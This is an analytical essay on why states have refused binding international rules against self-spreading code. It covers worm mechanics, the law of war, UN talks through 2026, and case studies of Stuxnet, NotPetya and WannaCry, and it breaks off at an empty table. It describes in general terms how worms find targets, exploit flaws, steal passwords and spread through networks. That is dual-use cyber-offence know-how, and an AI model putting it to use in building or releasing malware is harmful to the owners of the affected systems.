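# Why states accepted no binding rules against self-spreading code: their own offensive cyber programmes and the rival explanations

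## What is self-spreading code, and what rules cover it now?

Self-spreading code, usually called a computer worm, is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person acting at each step. Worms first became widely known in 1988, when one spread through the then-small internet. They have since caused billions of dollars of damage, and governments wrote several of them. Yet no treaty forbids governments to build or release worms. States have discussed the security of computer networks at the United Nations for more than twenty years, and they long ago banned biological weapons, whose effects also spread beyond anyone's control, so the lack of a treaty on worms needs explaining. Existing law does set some limits, and judging the explanations requires knowing what those limits are and how worms work.

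### How a worm spreads

A virus, in the narrow sense, attaches itself to a file and does nothing until somebody opens it. A worm needs no such help. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, broke its working into parts, and their scheme still serves. In the order of events:

1. The program finds another machine. The crudest method is scanning, which means trying network addresses in sequence or at random until a vulnerable machine answers. The worm can also carry a list of targets that its author drew up in advance, or read addresses off the machine it already occupies.
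2. It gets in. Often it sends an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to gain entry. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of, so no repair exists. A stolen password also works, even on machines with every repair installed.
3. It copies itself across and starts running. If the flaw lies in a service that is always on, the new copy starts at once. Worms that depend on somebody logging in or opening an attachment can lose days here.
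4. Both copies go back to the first step.
5. On some or all of the machines the payload runs. The payload is the part that does the intended work, such as destroying data, as distinct from the part that spreads it.

The payload is optional. Weaver and colleagues found that worms with no payload, or one that did not work, were by far the most common. A worm can spread even if its payload has a mistake, whereas a mistake in the spreading code usually stops it. Worms without a working payload still did harm through the load they put on machines and networks.

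The repetition in the fourth step makes infections grow exponentially. Suppose one machine is infected at the start, and each infected machine infects one more every half-hour. There are 1,024 infected machines after five hours, 65,536 after eight, and a little over a million after ten. A defender who notices at hour five and needs three hours to respond will then face 64 times as many infected machines.

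How fast a randomly scanning worm spreads depends on how quickly each copy tries addresses and what share of those addresses lead to vulnerable machines. The 2001 worm Code Red took over about 360,000 web servers. The internet's older numbering system has some 4.3 billion addresses, so roughly one in 12,000 led to a victim. A copy would hit one about every half-hour at seven tries a second, or about every three minutes at seventy. Growth slows near the end because more tries reach machines that are already infected. Code Red took roughly 12 hours to reach that point. Weaver and colleagues cite estimates that a cleverer scanner or a more widespread flaw could have cut this to 2 hours, and a scanner limited only by its connection's capacity could have cut it to less than 15 minutes.

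The same mechanics explain why an author may lose control of where the code goes. Nobody steers the copies, and no author has a full map of how other people's networks connect. Every copy can produce more, so switching off the first machine does little to stop the spread. Authors also misjudge their own code. Slammer, a 2003 worm, spread very fast because of an accident of design. The whole program fitted into a single packet of data, so it could send copies without waiting for replies.

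An author can limit self-spreading code by making it check each machine for the intended target and withhold the payload everywhere else, or by including a kill switch, which stops all further spread when someone triggers it. *Limiting viral spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) compares two well-known cases, Stuxnet and NotPetya. Stuxnet, which sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, reached over 100,000 computers but ran its payload only on equipment that matched the plant's. NotPetya, which several governments attributed to Russia, had no such check and wrecked machines around the world. Both spread beyond their intended targets, but Stuxnet shows that an author can limit the harm code does without containing its spread.

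### What a rule could forbid

A proposal to "ban worms" may mean a ban on building them, holding them, releasing them, or releasing them without limits on their spread. These bans would restrict a government to very different degrees.

Drafters of a ban on building worms would have to decide when a collection of parts becomes a forbidden worm, because a worm's parts are separable. By 2003, attackers were already using kits with ready-made scanning and copying code and a space for a new exploit. Slapper's author put a new exploit into the source code of an older worm, Scalper.

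A ban on possessing self-spreading code would cover stored worms and, if read broadly, the secret knowledge of software flaws that makes them work. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group that proposed norms for states and companies, reports governments' argument that they must keep at least some vulnerabilities secret, or very capable adversaries would go "undiscovered and unchecked".

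A ban on release would let states stockpile self-spreading code but not launch it. The narrowest version would forbid only release without limits. Kaminska and colleagues propose something close to this, a voluntary norm under which states should design their operations to prevent indiscriminate damage and review each design before launch. Strictly speaking, their norm limits harm rather than spread. Outsiders could judge compliance afterwards by taking the code apart, as analysts routinely do after an outbreak. Stuxnet would pass this test, but NotPetya would fail it.

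A major power could accept the narrowest rule and keep nearly every tool it meant to use with care. A wish to protect its arsenal would therefore explain refusing that rule less well than it explains refusing a ban on building or holding self-spreading code.

### What the law forbids in war

A binding rule is an obligation under international law, usually set by treaty. A state injured by a breach can demand reparation and may take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. A voluntary norm is a standard of conduct that states endorse politically without legal obligation. If one state ignores a norm, another can still protest, expel diplomats or impose sanctions that the law already allows.

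The binding rules most relevant to worms are in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked legal exercise from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, finds no treaty or customary rule that specifically prohibits any cyber capability, including worms. Cyber capabilities are still subject to the general ban on indiscriminate weapons, which are weapons that do not distinguish their target from everything else they reach.

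Rule 105 of Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017) applies that ban to code. A cyber weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. The manual is a restatement of the law by a group of experts, not a treaty, so its rules do not themselves bind any state. The obligation behind Rule 105 comes from customary law and from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

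A worm with a target check easily passes the first half of the test, but the second half is harder. According to the Leiden Law Blog's *Cyber warfare the definition challenge*, malware aimed at military networks clearly fails if it will unavoidably spread into civilian ones and its effects there are both harmful and foreseeable. CCDCOE considers a less obvious case, in which an imaginary state writes code that copies itself through civilian networks in search of one type of controller, which maintains military equipment. Where the code finds the controller, it makes the maintenance machines ruin the equipment. It only slows other computers for a while. CCDCOE considers this weapon lawful so long as civilians suffer no more than inconvenience, and an effective kill switch strengthens the argument that it is lawful. The commentary to Rule 105 reaches the same conclusion about "Stuxnet-like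 malware".

So the law of war permits code to spread itself, even widely and through civilian machines, unless it does uncontrolled damage as it spreads.

The United States has accepted, on paper, a wartime limit on the worst kind of self-spreading code. *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of the US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war, states that the law of war does not prohibit the development of novel cyber weapons, but that a destructive virus programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably within civilian internet systems would be an unlawful weapon. American diplomats had told a UN expert group much the same in 2012–13, a little more cautiously, and had themselves drawn the comparison with biological weapons. The concession was probably easy to make, since a weapon that destroys at random has little appeal to a military that depends on the same networks.

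Another weakness of the wartime rule is that the meaning of "attack" is disputed. Kaminska and colleagues note that the Tallinn Manual does not count destroying data as an attack unless physical harm follows. France uses a broader definition, which includes operations that stop a system from providing its service, even temporarily. A worm that wiped every disk in a country's tax offices but injured nobody might be an unlawful attack under France's definition but not count as an attack under the Tallinn Manual's.

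States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons while still studying or developing them, to determine whether using them would be lawful. This duty applies in peacetime as well as in war, but it does not stop a government from writing a worm that passes the review.

The question of further limits remains open. The UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on the security of information technology, held its first substantive session in July 2026. In a working paper for that forum, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to discuss in more depth operations that do non-physical damage, and to consider whether existing law is enough for increasingly autonomous capabilities or whether "additional limits are needed".

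### The gap in peacetime

All of this applies only in armed conflict, and governments conduct most of their cyber operations outside one. In peacetime, the strongest binding rule is the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force. The US Department of Defense takes it to cover cyber operations whose effects resemble those of conventional force, such as a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area or plane crashes caused by disabling air traffic control. A worm that erases data on a hundred thousand office computers has no such effects. Other general rules, on sovereignty and on intervention in another state's affairs, may apply, but states disagree about what they require. Criminal-law treaties cover private individuals who write worms, but not the conduct of governments.

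After the NotPetya attack, the United States called it "reckless and indiscriminate" and Britain condemned its "indiscriminate design", both using the vocabulary of the law of war. But as of 2021, according to Kaminska and colleagues, no state had formally said that the attack violated international law. It was also hard to treat as a purely peacetime case, because it took place during the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, though most of the damage fell outside Ukraine. Governments can have other reasons to avoid a legal accusation, so their silence does not prove that no rule applied, but a rule that victims do not invoke does little to restrain future attackers.

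In 2015 a UN expert group set out eleven voluntary norms, which cover some uses of self-spreading code. Under one of them, states should not conduct activity, contrary to their legal obligations, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, criticises this norm as vague because states have no common definition of critical infrastructure. German law, for instance, lists only some hospitals, so on a literal reading the norm might not cover an operation against a smaller one. The word "intentionally" is at least as much of a problem for worms, because code that escapes its author's control may wreck a hospital the author never meant to attack.

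An attempt to raise the problem at the UN only partly succeeded. In 2020 two early drafts of a working group's report listed increasing automation and autonomy in cyber operations as a specific concern, and Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands supported the wording. The final report of March 2021 could contain only what every state accepted, so the concern went into the chair's summary, a separate document for points without consensus.

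Two proposals from outside government go further, though neither creates a legal duty. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace says states should not take over the general public's devices en masse. Interface treats using worms without safeguards, such as a reliable kill switch, as a loss of operational control that calls for a firm response.

In peacetime, then, a government may build and keep a worm. No binding rule clearly forbids releasing it with no limit on its spread if it kills nobody and causes no physical damage.

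### The rival explanations

The self-interest explanation is that the major powers refused binding limits because they had offensive cyber programmes (standing capacities to enter, spy on, disrupt or damage other parties' computer systems) and valued the tools a treaty would have limited. A second explanation is that a ban would have been hard to enforce because attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation, was so difficult. A third is that private companies ran most of the networks that worms crossed, and governments could not simply make promises on their behalf. Another possibility is that too few people died to prompt a treaty. Interface knew of no state-backed operation with a public and direct link to an injury or death, and Pentagon lawyers had observed in 1999 that states do not ordinarily negotiate treaties until they begin to feel the consequences of a problem. The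 last explanation is that technical teams contained the outbreaks quickly, so the pressure for a treaty faded before diplomats could act on it.

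## What binding limits were proposed, and what did the refusing states say?

All of these explanations make sense only if someone offered the major powers a binding limit and they refused it. Russia made most of the offers, beginning in 1998, and was still making them in October 2026. The United States and most of its allies have declined throughout. Their stated reasons amount to another rival explanation, that the proposed treaties were bad. Whether that is right depends on what Russia proposed, which was always much more than a ban on worms.

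### From the first resolution to the 2017 deadlock

Russia raised the subject in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in 1998. Tikk's history of the talks for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, *Cyber arms control and resilience*, attributes this to Russian wariness of American information-warfare doctrines and of how fast the technology was spreading. The Assembly adopted the Russian resolution without a vote, according to a UN fact sheet, *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019). This resolution and its yearly successors mainly invited governments to send in their views, so there was little to object to. A year later the UN General Assembly (1999) asked whether it was advisable to develop "international principles" for the security of information systems, but it did not ask for a treaty.

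Russia's own views went further, in that it wanted a ban on "information weapons". Tikk quotes the definition Russia gave in the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General* (1999), a collection of governments' replies. The definition began with means of damaging another state's "information resources, processes and systems", which clearly include a worm that wipes disks. But it also covered the use of information to the detriment of a state's political and social systems, and "the mass manipulation of a State's population", which could just as easily include a foreign broadcaster.

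The United States used the same channel, for instance in a reply that the UN (2004) circulated that December. According to Tikk, the United States argued for twenty years, with little change, that international law already covered what states do with information technology, so no new regulation was needed.

From 2004, most of the discussion took place in groups of governmental experts, which met in private and could issue a report only if every member agreed. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States sat in all five groups between 2004 and 2017, so any of them could block a conclusion it disliked. The first group, of 15 countries under a Russian chair, produced no report. Its members could not agree whether information technology threatened international peace at all. According to the UN fact sheet, they also considered whether to discuss the content of information or only the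 infrastructure that carries it. That question came directly from the Russian definition and kept coming up.

Cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during the Russo-Georgian war in 2008 made the threat harder to deny. The next three groups reached consensus, in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The 2013 report said international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to states' use of computer networks, and the 2015 report contained the eleven voluntary norms. These were real agreements between rivals, but they added no new binding rule.

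Russia also made proposals outside the expert groups. In 2011 it and China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft international code of conduct for information security. The same four states, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, sent a revised version in 2015. Tikk reports that both drafts stretched the language of familiar legal rules and gained little support.

American officials did not always dismiss the idea. When asked about Russia's suggestions in June 2010, General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, indicated some interest in exploring them, though nothing seems to have come of it. *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control* (Ford 2010), an essay by an American arms-control specialist who was himself sceptical, reports the remark.

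The fifth expert group, with 25 members, was meant to work out how international law applies to cyber operations, but it failed in 2017. This time the objectors included Russia and China. Chatham House's comment *Cyberattack Revelations Appear to Undercut Russia's UN Efforts* (2018) reports that they opposed any mention of international humanitarian law, self-defence or countermeasures, arguing that such language would militarise cyberspace. Tikk adds that China rejected the application of humanitarian law to cyberattacks and suggested that the UN Charter forbids any use of force in cyberspace.

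This matters a lot for worms because humanitarian law bans indiscriminate weapons. The governments that wanted a new treaty were resisting the one body of binding law that already limits how a worm may behave. They argued that writing rules for cyberwar can make it look normal. Russia's exact position is a bit unclear, since Tikk says it has consistently listed self-defence among the legal principles to keep. Perhaps it objected more to spelling out that right for cyberspace than to the right itself.

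### Rival resolutions and a permanent forum

After the deadlock, the General Assembly passed no resolution on the subject in 2017, but it passed two in December 2018. Russia's resolution set up an open-ended working group that every UN member could join. The United States opposed both the content and the format, and sponsored its own resolution, which set up another expert group. Tikk describes the Russian track as aimed at arms control with legally binding instruments, and the American one as confined to voluntary norms in peacetime.

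Neither resolution contained a treaty text, so support for Russia's resolutions doesn't necessarily mean support for binding rules. In November 2022 the First Committee approved another Russian draft by 112 votes to 52, with 10 abstentions, the Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Комитет ООН принял российский проект резолюции в сфере информационной безопасности*. Among other things, the text called on states to keep exchanging views about a regular dialogue, which a government could easily support without wanting a ban on anything.

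A second working group, from 2021 to 2025, ended in agreement. According to IISD, a Canadian institute that follows UN negotiations, the group's final report listed malicious software among existing and potential threats and said that voluntary norms can reduce the risks to peace. The group also agreed to create the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum open to all 193 UN members (interface, *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*). In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) welcomed the group's "successful conclusion". The forum suited both camps because it left open whether the rules it discussed would become binding.

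The dispute resumed at the Global Mechanism's first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July 2026. The Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии* that Russia and a number of other states wanted any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, insisted on voluntary ones. NAIIS, an association of Russian experts, took part in a preparatory meeting. In *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), it asked for additional obligations that would take into account the concept of a UN Convention on International Information Security. It expected this to help prevent the proliferation of malicious software and hardware, among other benefits.

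Self-spreading code was not prominent at the session. Russia asked for discussion of four threats:

- technology companies that work for armies and intelligence services;
- the offensive use of information technology;
- hidden functions that developers build into their products for intelligence services;
- satellite internet in low orbit, which Russia said some countries use to incite protests abroad.

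A worm would come under the second heading, but so would most other things a military hacker does. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the top concerns across all delegations as ransomware, critical infrastructure, AI and quantum computing, hackers acting for states, commercial intrusion tools and disinformation. Some ransomware spreads by itself, most famously WannaCry in 2017, but delegations that complain about ransomware are normally complaining about criminals who use it to extort money.

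The argument continued in the First Committee in October 2026. Russia submitted a draft resolution that favoured a legally binding treaty centred on national sovereignty, according to the Senegalese news site PressAfrik. France said Russia's conduct was incompatible with the principles Russia advocates in the committee. Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Global Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from inside. Australia supported the criticism and Iran softened it. The Russian delegation called the accusations baseless and said its text was neutral in substance and faithful to earlier UN work.

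### The closest approach to a rule on worms

Russia's broad plans for a ban covered worms. In a 2015 article that Tikk cites, senior Russian military officials divided information weapons into electromagnetic, software and hardware weapons, and listed computer worms under software with viruses and Trojan programs. Russian doctrine sought to prohibit the development, dissemination and use of information weapons. For worms, this would have meant the most demanding kind of ban, one on building them at all. The prohibition would also have covered many other weapons, including radio jammers, which the officials listed as electromagnetic weapons. Armies use jammers routinely, and it is hard to imagine any major military, including Russia's, giving them up.

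The working group of 2019 to 2021 came closer to addressing self-spreading code. In January 2020 Switzerland told it that most cyber operations had been precise, but that in some recent cases attackers had used cyber tools "at random", with harmful effects they had not intended. The group's two early drafts then included the concern about automation and autonomy, and of the states that supported it, the Netherlands gave the clearest reason. It said that such operations are, "once launched, outside the control of the initiators", so nobody can ensure that they will comply with international law. This is more or less the argument for a rule on worms.

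A single objection was enough to remove a sentence from the report, so the concern's later move to the chair's summary does not show that the major powers were the ones who objected. The sentence was also not a proposed rule on worms. It was in the part of the report about threats and proposed no limits. Nor was it only about worms. Kaminska and colleagues point out that it conflated automation, which makes NotPetya spread, with autonomy, a term from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. A state might have objected to the mention of autonomy but not to the mention of automation.

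None of the proposals from 1998 to 2026 described here was a treaty text on self-spreading code alone. When Kaminska and colleagues looked in 2021 for efforts to deal with automated attacks, they cited non-binding ones, including the Global Commission's norm against taking over the public's devices and the Paris Call of 2018, a French-backed declaration that refers to "significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm" from malicious activity in peacetime. The powers refused broad treaties, and there is no known case of anyone proposing a narrow one to them. Such a proposal is hard to rule out, because a draft dropped in a private expert group might have left few traces.

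This makes it harder to conclude, from the lack of a treaty on worms alone, that the powers wanted to keep their worms. A government's rejection of a ban on radio jammers, Trojans, worms and possibly foreign news does not show what it thinks about worms in particular.

### Existing law is enough

The refusing states' main legal argument was that existing rules already covered cyberspace and that governments should apply them. Chatham House describes this as the general Western view in 2018, along with the view that states still needed to clarify how they interpreted those rules. Instead of a treaty, the United States offered voluntary norms, measures to build confidence between states, and punishment. Its 2018 cyber strategy promised "swift, costly and transparent consequences" for irresponsible behaviour, and the State Department recommended preparing a range of such responses below the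 threshold of the use of force.

The argument that existing law is enough is fairly good for wartime, since the law of armed conflict already prohibits a worm that destroys uncontrollably. A new treaty would have added precision and perhaps some political weight.

The argument that existing law is enough is much weaker in peacetime, because a worm that destroys data and kills nobody breaks no rule that states agree on. NotPetya was the obvious chance to make that case, but the governments that condemned it made no legal accusation. In May 2018, three months after Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, its attorney general gave a speech setting out the British position that sovereignty in cyberspace is a principle and not a rule that a state can breach. Tikk notes that this view justifies cyber operations that infringe another state's sovereignty. It also removed one of the better legal grounds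 that a victim of NotPetya could have used. So Britain clarified the law, as Western states had said governments should, but in a way that left more room for cyber operations in peacetime.

The refusing states can partly defend their position by citing 2017, when they tried to get agreement on how existing law applies and Russia and China obstructed it. After that, they could reasonably doubt that talks on a new treaty would go any better. But the 2017 dispute was largely about the law of war, self-defence and countermeasures, and settling it would not obviously have produced a rule against a peacetime attack like NotPetya.

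### "Information security" and speech

Western governments' objection about content was political. They said Russia's approach would "legitimize repressive state practices" (quoted by Chatham House), because a treaty on information security could give governments a legal basis for censorship.

Ford traces the worry to Russian military thinking. American strategists thought of a cyberattack as one computer harming another. Russian military writers had a wider idea, which overlapped with the American one on the technical side but also had a psychological side, concerning the beliefs of soldiers and whole populations. One Russian author held that "any technical, biological, or social means or system" could be an information weapon. In the 1990s some Russian thinkers believed that outside influence could undermine their society as seriously as an attack on its computers, and they urged resistance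 to "information expansionism". A government that sees the threat this way wants arms control to cover uncensored foreign websites too.

This objection to the 1999 definition seems to me hard to answer, because the definition includes manipulating a population. The objection is weaker against the 2015 list of electromagnetic, software and hardware weapons, which concerns destroying or disabling information systems and includes nothing about public opinion.

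But an article by military officials is not a treaty offer, and Russian diplomats kept returning to the wider idea. Russia's 2018 resolution cited a largely forgotten 1981 UN declaration on non-interference, which includes states' right to develop their own "system of information and mass media". At the July 2026 session, the Russian delegate said the greatest danger was the use of information technology to undermine sovereignty and territorial integrity and to interfere in internal affairs. The complaint about satellites and protests fits the same pattern. Western diplomats had good reason to expect that treaty talks would eventually turn to content.

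But the objection applies to only part of what Russia wanted. Ford himself separates the technical side of Russian thinking from the psychological side, and a treaty could have dealt with only the technical side. A ban on releasing worms that destroy data at random would give no government a pretext to block a newspaper.

### Distrust of the sponsors

Many in the West also doubted that Russia would keep to a treaty, or that it had proposed one in good faith. Ford compared the cyber proposals with a treaty on weapons in outer space that Russia and China had long promoted. The space treaty would have banned weapons placed in orbit, including the space-based missile defences that the two countries did not want America to have. It would not have banned the ground-based missiles that Russia and China could use to shoot down satellites. Ford advised asking whom any such treaty would really restrain.

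Russia's conduct gave the doubters plenty of evidence to cite. Just before Russia was due to present its new resolution, Britain and its allies publicly accused Russian military intelligence of a series of cyberattacks. One was an attempt to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which oversees a treaty Russia has joined. Writing soon afterwards, in October 2018, Chatham House suspected that the allies had held the announcement back for almost six months to weaken Russia's position. The timing may well have been tactical, but that doesn't affect whether the accusations were true. And if the governments that attributed NotPetya to Russia were right, Russia released one of the most destructive worms on record while campaigning for a ban on information weapons.

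Rivals that distrust each other have often signed arms agreements, usually with some means of checking on one another, so the argument that distrust justifies refusing a treaty depends heavily on the claim that nobody could check a ban on code. Even if Russia had broken a treaty, the victims of NotPetya could have called the attack a breach of a specific promise and used the legal remedies for that breach. But a treaty restrains the states that obey it more than the ones that cheat, so a government that expects to obey will see it as a bad deal.

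### The Russian and Chinese reply

Russia and China say the West's own cyberweapons are the real obstacle to binding limits. In the 2015 article, Russian officials accused Western countries, especially the United States, of developing and spreading cyberweapons "practically with no controls". In July 2026, just after the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia, the Russian delegate called the European accusations against his country false and fabricated, and said the accusers had produced no evidence. He pointed out that NATO had declared cyberspace a theatre of military operations, and claimed that its members rehearse attacks on Russian infrastructure in regular exercises. He also said a long-standing consensus against the hostile use of information technology was collapsing because several states now wrote offensive operations into their official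 doctrine.

China's delegate made a similar case without naming the United States. He said one country was seeking absolute superiority, was building AI into its strategy for offensive cyber operations, and spoke openly of using its capabilities to destroy other countries' critical infrastructure. The American delegate replied that threats come from particular countries, promised to name them as the work went on, and named Iran first.

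These speeches are accusations by interested parties, and they don't answer the objection about content. They do offer a different reading of the Western refusal, in which the talk of free speech and existing law is cover for a wish to keep an advantage. But Russia is badly placed to complain about offensive operations. Tikk observes that it has been using the same techniques and tools that it accuses the United States of using, perhaps to show that it had taken note of the American precedent. A regime against the spread of cyberweapons would then mostly restrain countries that do not yet have advanced capabilities, and Russia could go on sponsoring it without giving up much.

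### Why did nobody offer a narrower rule?

If content and bad faith had been the only problems, the refusing states could have proposed a short technical text of their own that did not cover information as such. Ford, who was sceptical, still thought in 2010 that there might be "some symbolic value" in banning certain particularly indiscriminate techniques to establish a norm against them. The United States already accepted such a limit in wartime. After NotPetya, President Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said that "any malware that propagates recklessly, without bounds" violates every standard of proportionality and discrimination. A treaty applying that standard in peacetime would amount to a rule on worms, but the United States is not known to have proposed one.

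There are innocent explanations for the lack of an American counter-proposal. Once a UN negotiation on binding rules had begun, the United States could not have limited it to worms. Russia had shown that it could win votes in the General Assembly by two to one, and it would have brought its own amendments. The United States could have refused to sign the result, but other countries would still have joined a treaty that endorsed control of information. American officials may also have thought a ban impossible to verify, or not worth the trouble. The missing counter-proposal therefore counts somewhat against the stated reasons, but it does not show what the unstated ones were.

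Russia could also have proposed a narrow text. Western states would have found it awkward to refuse, because they could not have complained about censorship. But the text would have done nothing about foreign media, and it would have covered code like NotPetya, which several governments say Russia released in 2017. Tikk finds that Russia and the United States were both reluctant to give any further guarantee against cyber operations below the threshold of the use of force. NotPetya was below that threshold, as are most of the operations that governments are known to have carried out.

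## Which states built self-spreading tools, and why?

The self-interest explanation holds only if the powers that refused limits had self-spreading code and valued it. There is good evidence that the United States and Russia built worms, though neither government has formally admitted it. It is much less certain how much they valued these worms, because a government can care a lot about hacking without caring much about worms.

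### Why Stuxnet began to spread by itself

The first version of Stuxnet hardly spread. Its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems Iran kept off the internet. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, this version copied itself only into project files for Step 7, the Siemens software for programming industrial controllers. It reached a new computer when someone passed on an infected file by removable drive or email. Kaminska and colleagues, citing a press investigation, say a recruited insider brought it into the plant. Someone uploaded a sample to a public malware-checking service in 2007, but antivirus companies took another six years to recognise it.

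In 2009 the attackers changed both the payload and the delivery. The code now had to spread by itself to reach a new target, the system that drives the centrifuges' motors. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the fullest study of how the code worked inside the plant, suggests that the attackers could no longer infect the computers of authorised staff directly, or perhaps that outside firms looked after the new target.

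Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* traces the new versions to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. From there Stuxnet spread through local networks using flaws in Windows, shared folders and a password built into a Siemens database program. It also copied itself onto removable drives, and a zero-day exploit ran it as soon as somebody viewed the drive's contents. Somebody still had to carry the drive, but they didn't need to know it was infected. Stuxnet probably reached the computers that engineers use to program controllers this way, because those computers are often not on any network.

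Once there, Stuxnet looked for a particular type of Siemens controller connected to frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. About once a month the payload interfered with the centrifuges. In one attack it raised their speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. In the next it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. Langner thinks the aim was to wear the rotors out gradually, so that the Iranians would blame their own engineering. He estimates that this set the programme back by two years, but says nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

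Stuxnet's developers limited its spread. A copy on a removable drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the code stopped infecting new drives after 24 June 2012. It never tried random internet addresses. Even so, only about 60% of the infected computers that Symantec had counted by late September 2010 were in Iran. According to Langner, contractors carried infected laptops to their other clients, whose own contractors carried the code further, until it spread abroad through private links between company networks.

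Analysts disagree about whether the attackers meant the code to spread outside Natanz. Kaminska and colleagues think this spread was very probably unintentional. Langner points out that the code reported the name and address of each infected machine back to the attackers, and infers that they must have expected outside infections and wanted to monitor them. These reports could have identified other clients of Iran's nuclear contractors, and perhaps nuclear sites the attackers did not know about. Langner's view seems more convincing for infections around those contractors. The infection of Chevron, an American oil company that suffered no damage, was more likely a by-product that the attackers tolerated.

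The attackers could not have predicted how far it would spread. Of the 12,000 infections that Symantec traced to their origin, 69% involved the March 2010 version, which started from a single infection at one company. An almost identical version, which they planted at that company and two others over the next two months, spread much less. Symantec warns that its sample was small, but if the difference is real, it came from the networks rather than the code.

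Neither the United States nor Israel has formally accepted responsibility, but the attribution is firm because several senior officials described the operation to the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger in 2012.

### NotPetya and the tax software

Stuxnet's developers started with a few companies near one plant, while NotPetya's started with M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting program in Ukraine. Organisations of every kind that filed taxes there used it, including multinational firms. The NotPetya attackers stole an administrator's password, took over the server that sent out updates, and added a backdoor to the program. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security company ESET, explains that the backdoor hid its messages in M.E.Doc's routine requests for updates, so it didn't need its own server, which might have looked suspicious.

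The data it collected included the registration number that identifies each organisation doing business in Ukraine. Kaminska and colleagues take this as a sign that the attackers wanted the code to spread widely and to know whom they had reached. The attackers could also have used the numbers to choose among their victims and spare hospitals, for instance, at least as first points of entry, but the payload was not selective.

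NotPetya went out on 27 June 2017. On each new machine it did the following:

1. It searched the computer's memory for passwords, using a modified copy of Mimikatz, a freely available tool.
2. If it found an administrator's password, it used Windows' own management tools to copy itself to other machines on the network. This worked even on machines with every repair installed.
3. It also tried EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, which worked only on machines without the repair.
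4. It encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs in order to start, and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Paying was pointless, because the authors had made recovery very unlikely.

Kaminska and colleagues rate stolen passwords as the more effective of NotPetya's ways of spreading. NotPetya travelled through the internal networks of companies with an office in Ukraine, rather than scanning the internet for victims. That is how it reached the shipping firm Maersk, which reported losing 49,000 laptops.

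NotPetya's creators may have expected it to stay mostly in Ukraine and not cared much if it spread further. In May 2017, according to ESET, the same group had used M.E.Doc to distribute XData, another program that encrypted files and moved automatically through a victim's network. XData stayed mostly in Ukraine. This explanation fits the evidence better than a plan to attack Maersk, though only NotPetya's creators could settle the question.

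The attribution of NotPetya to Russia is about as firm as an attribution can be without a confession or a trial. ESET tied the NotPetya outbreak to a group it calls TeleBots. ESET's *New TeleBots backdoor* (2018) then presented technical evidence connecting the group with Industroyer, the malware behind a blackout in Ukraine in December 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses four named officers from one Russian military intelligence unit of developing parts of NotPetya. No court has tested these charges, and Russia denies responsibility.

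### How an American exploit ended up in two worms

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, wrote EternalBlue. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools, eventually including EternalBlue. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they obtained the tools.

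The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised what it had lost. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. The WannaCry worm spread worldwide on 12 May, four weeks after the exploit was published and two months after the patch, which many organisations had not installed. NotPetya followed on 27 June.

WannaCry had a much cruder design than the other two. Each copy tried addresses on the local network and random ones across the internet. Where the EternalBlue exploit worked, WannaCry installed itself, encrypted the files and demanded a ransom, without checking for a particular target. It had a kill switch that stopped it if a certain web address answered, but its creators may have meant this as a way to avoid analysis. The United States and several allies blamed North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged a North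 Korean programmer, partly because WannaCry shared code with earlier North Korean malware. North Korea denies responsibility. The attribution is fairly strong, but the purpose is less clear because the ransom brought in very little for an attack of that size.

EternalBlue is an exploit that does not spread by itself, although it is sometimes treated as proof that the United States built worms. On the public record, the NSA used it to get into chosen targets, and other people built the worms. The episode is strong evidence that the agency valued secret software flaws, since it kept this one secret for years in a product that American hospitals and companies also used, but it is weak evidence on whether the agency valued self-spreading code. A ban on releasing worms would not have applied to EternalBlue while the NSA held it, though a ban on possessing the parts of a worm might have.

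### Other worms tied to states

Researchers and prosecutors have linked several less famous worms to governments. The evidence varies a lot.

| Worm | How it spread | State blamed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
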